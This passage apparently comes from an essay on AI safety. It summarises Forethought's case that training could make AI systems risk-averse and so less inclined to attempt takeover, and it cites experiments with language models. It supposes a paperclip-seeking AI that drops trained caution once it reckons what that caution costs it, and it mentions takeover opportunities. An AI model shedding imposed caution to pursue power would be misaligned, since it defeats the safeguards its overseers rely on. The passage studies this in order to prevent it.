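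Forethought adds that the agent would satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so nobody could drain its money through a series of trades. But an agent can be consistent and still want to change. Suppose an AI wants each paperclip as much as the one before and can always turn a dollar into a paperclip. If training made it cautious about dollars without changing this goal, its caution would be a habit like Leila's, which it could abandon once it worked out how many paperclips it was giving up.

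Forethought conjectures that training would change the goal itself. An AI that chose irrationally, or misjudged what money could buy, would do badly in the rest of its training, so the easiest way for it to become cautious about money is to stop valuing every paperclip equally. In early experiments that Forethought cites, language models that learned risk aversion with small sums were still substantially, though imperfectly, risk-averse at astronomical stakes. Developers can't safely test whether this would hold if an AI had a real opportunity to take over.
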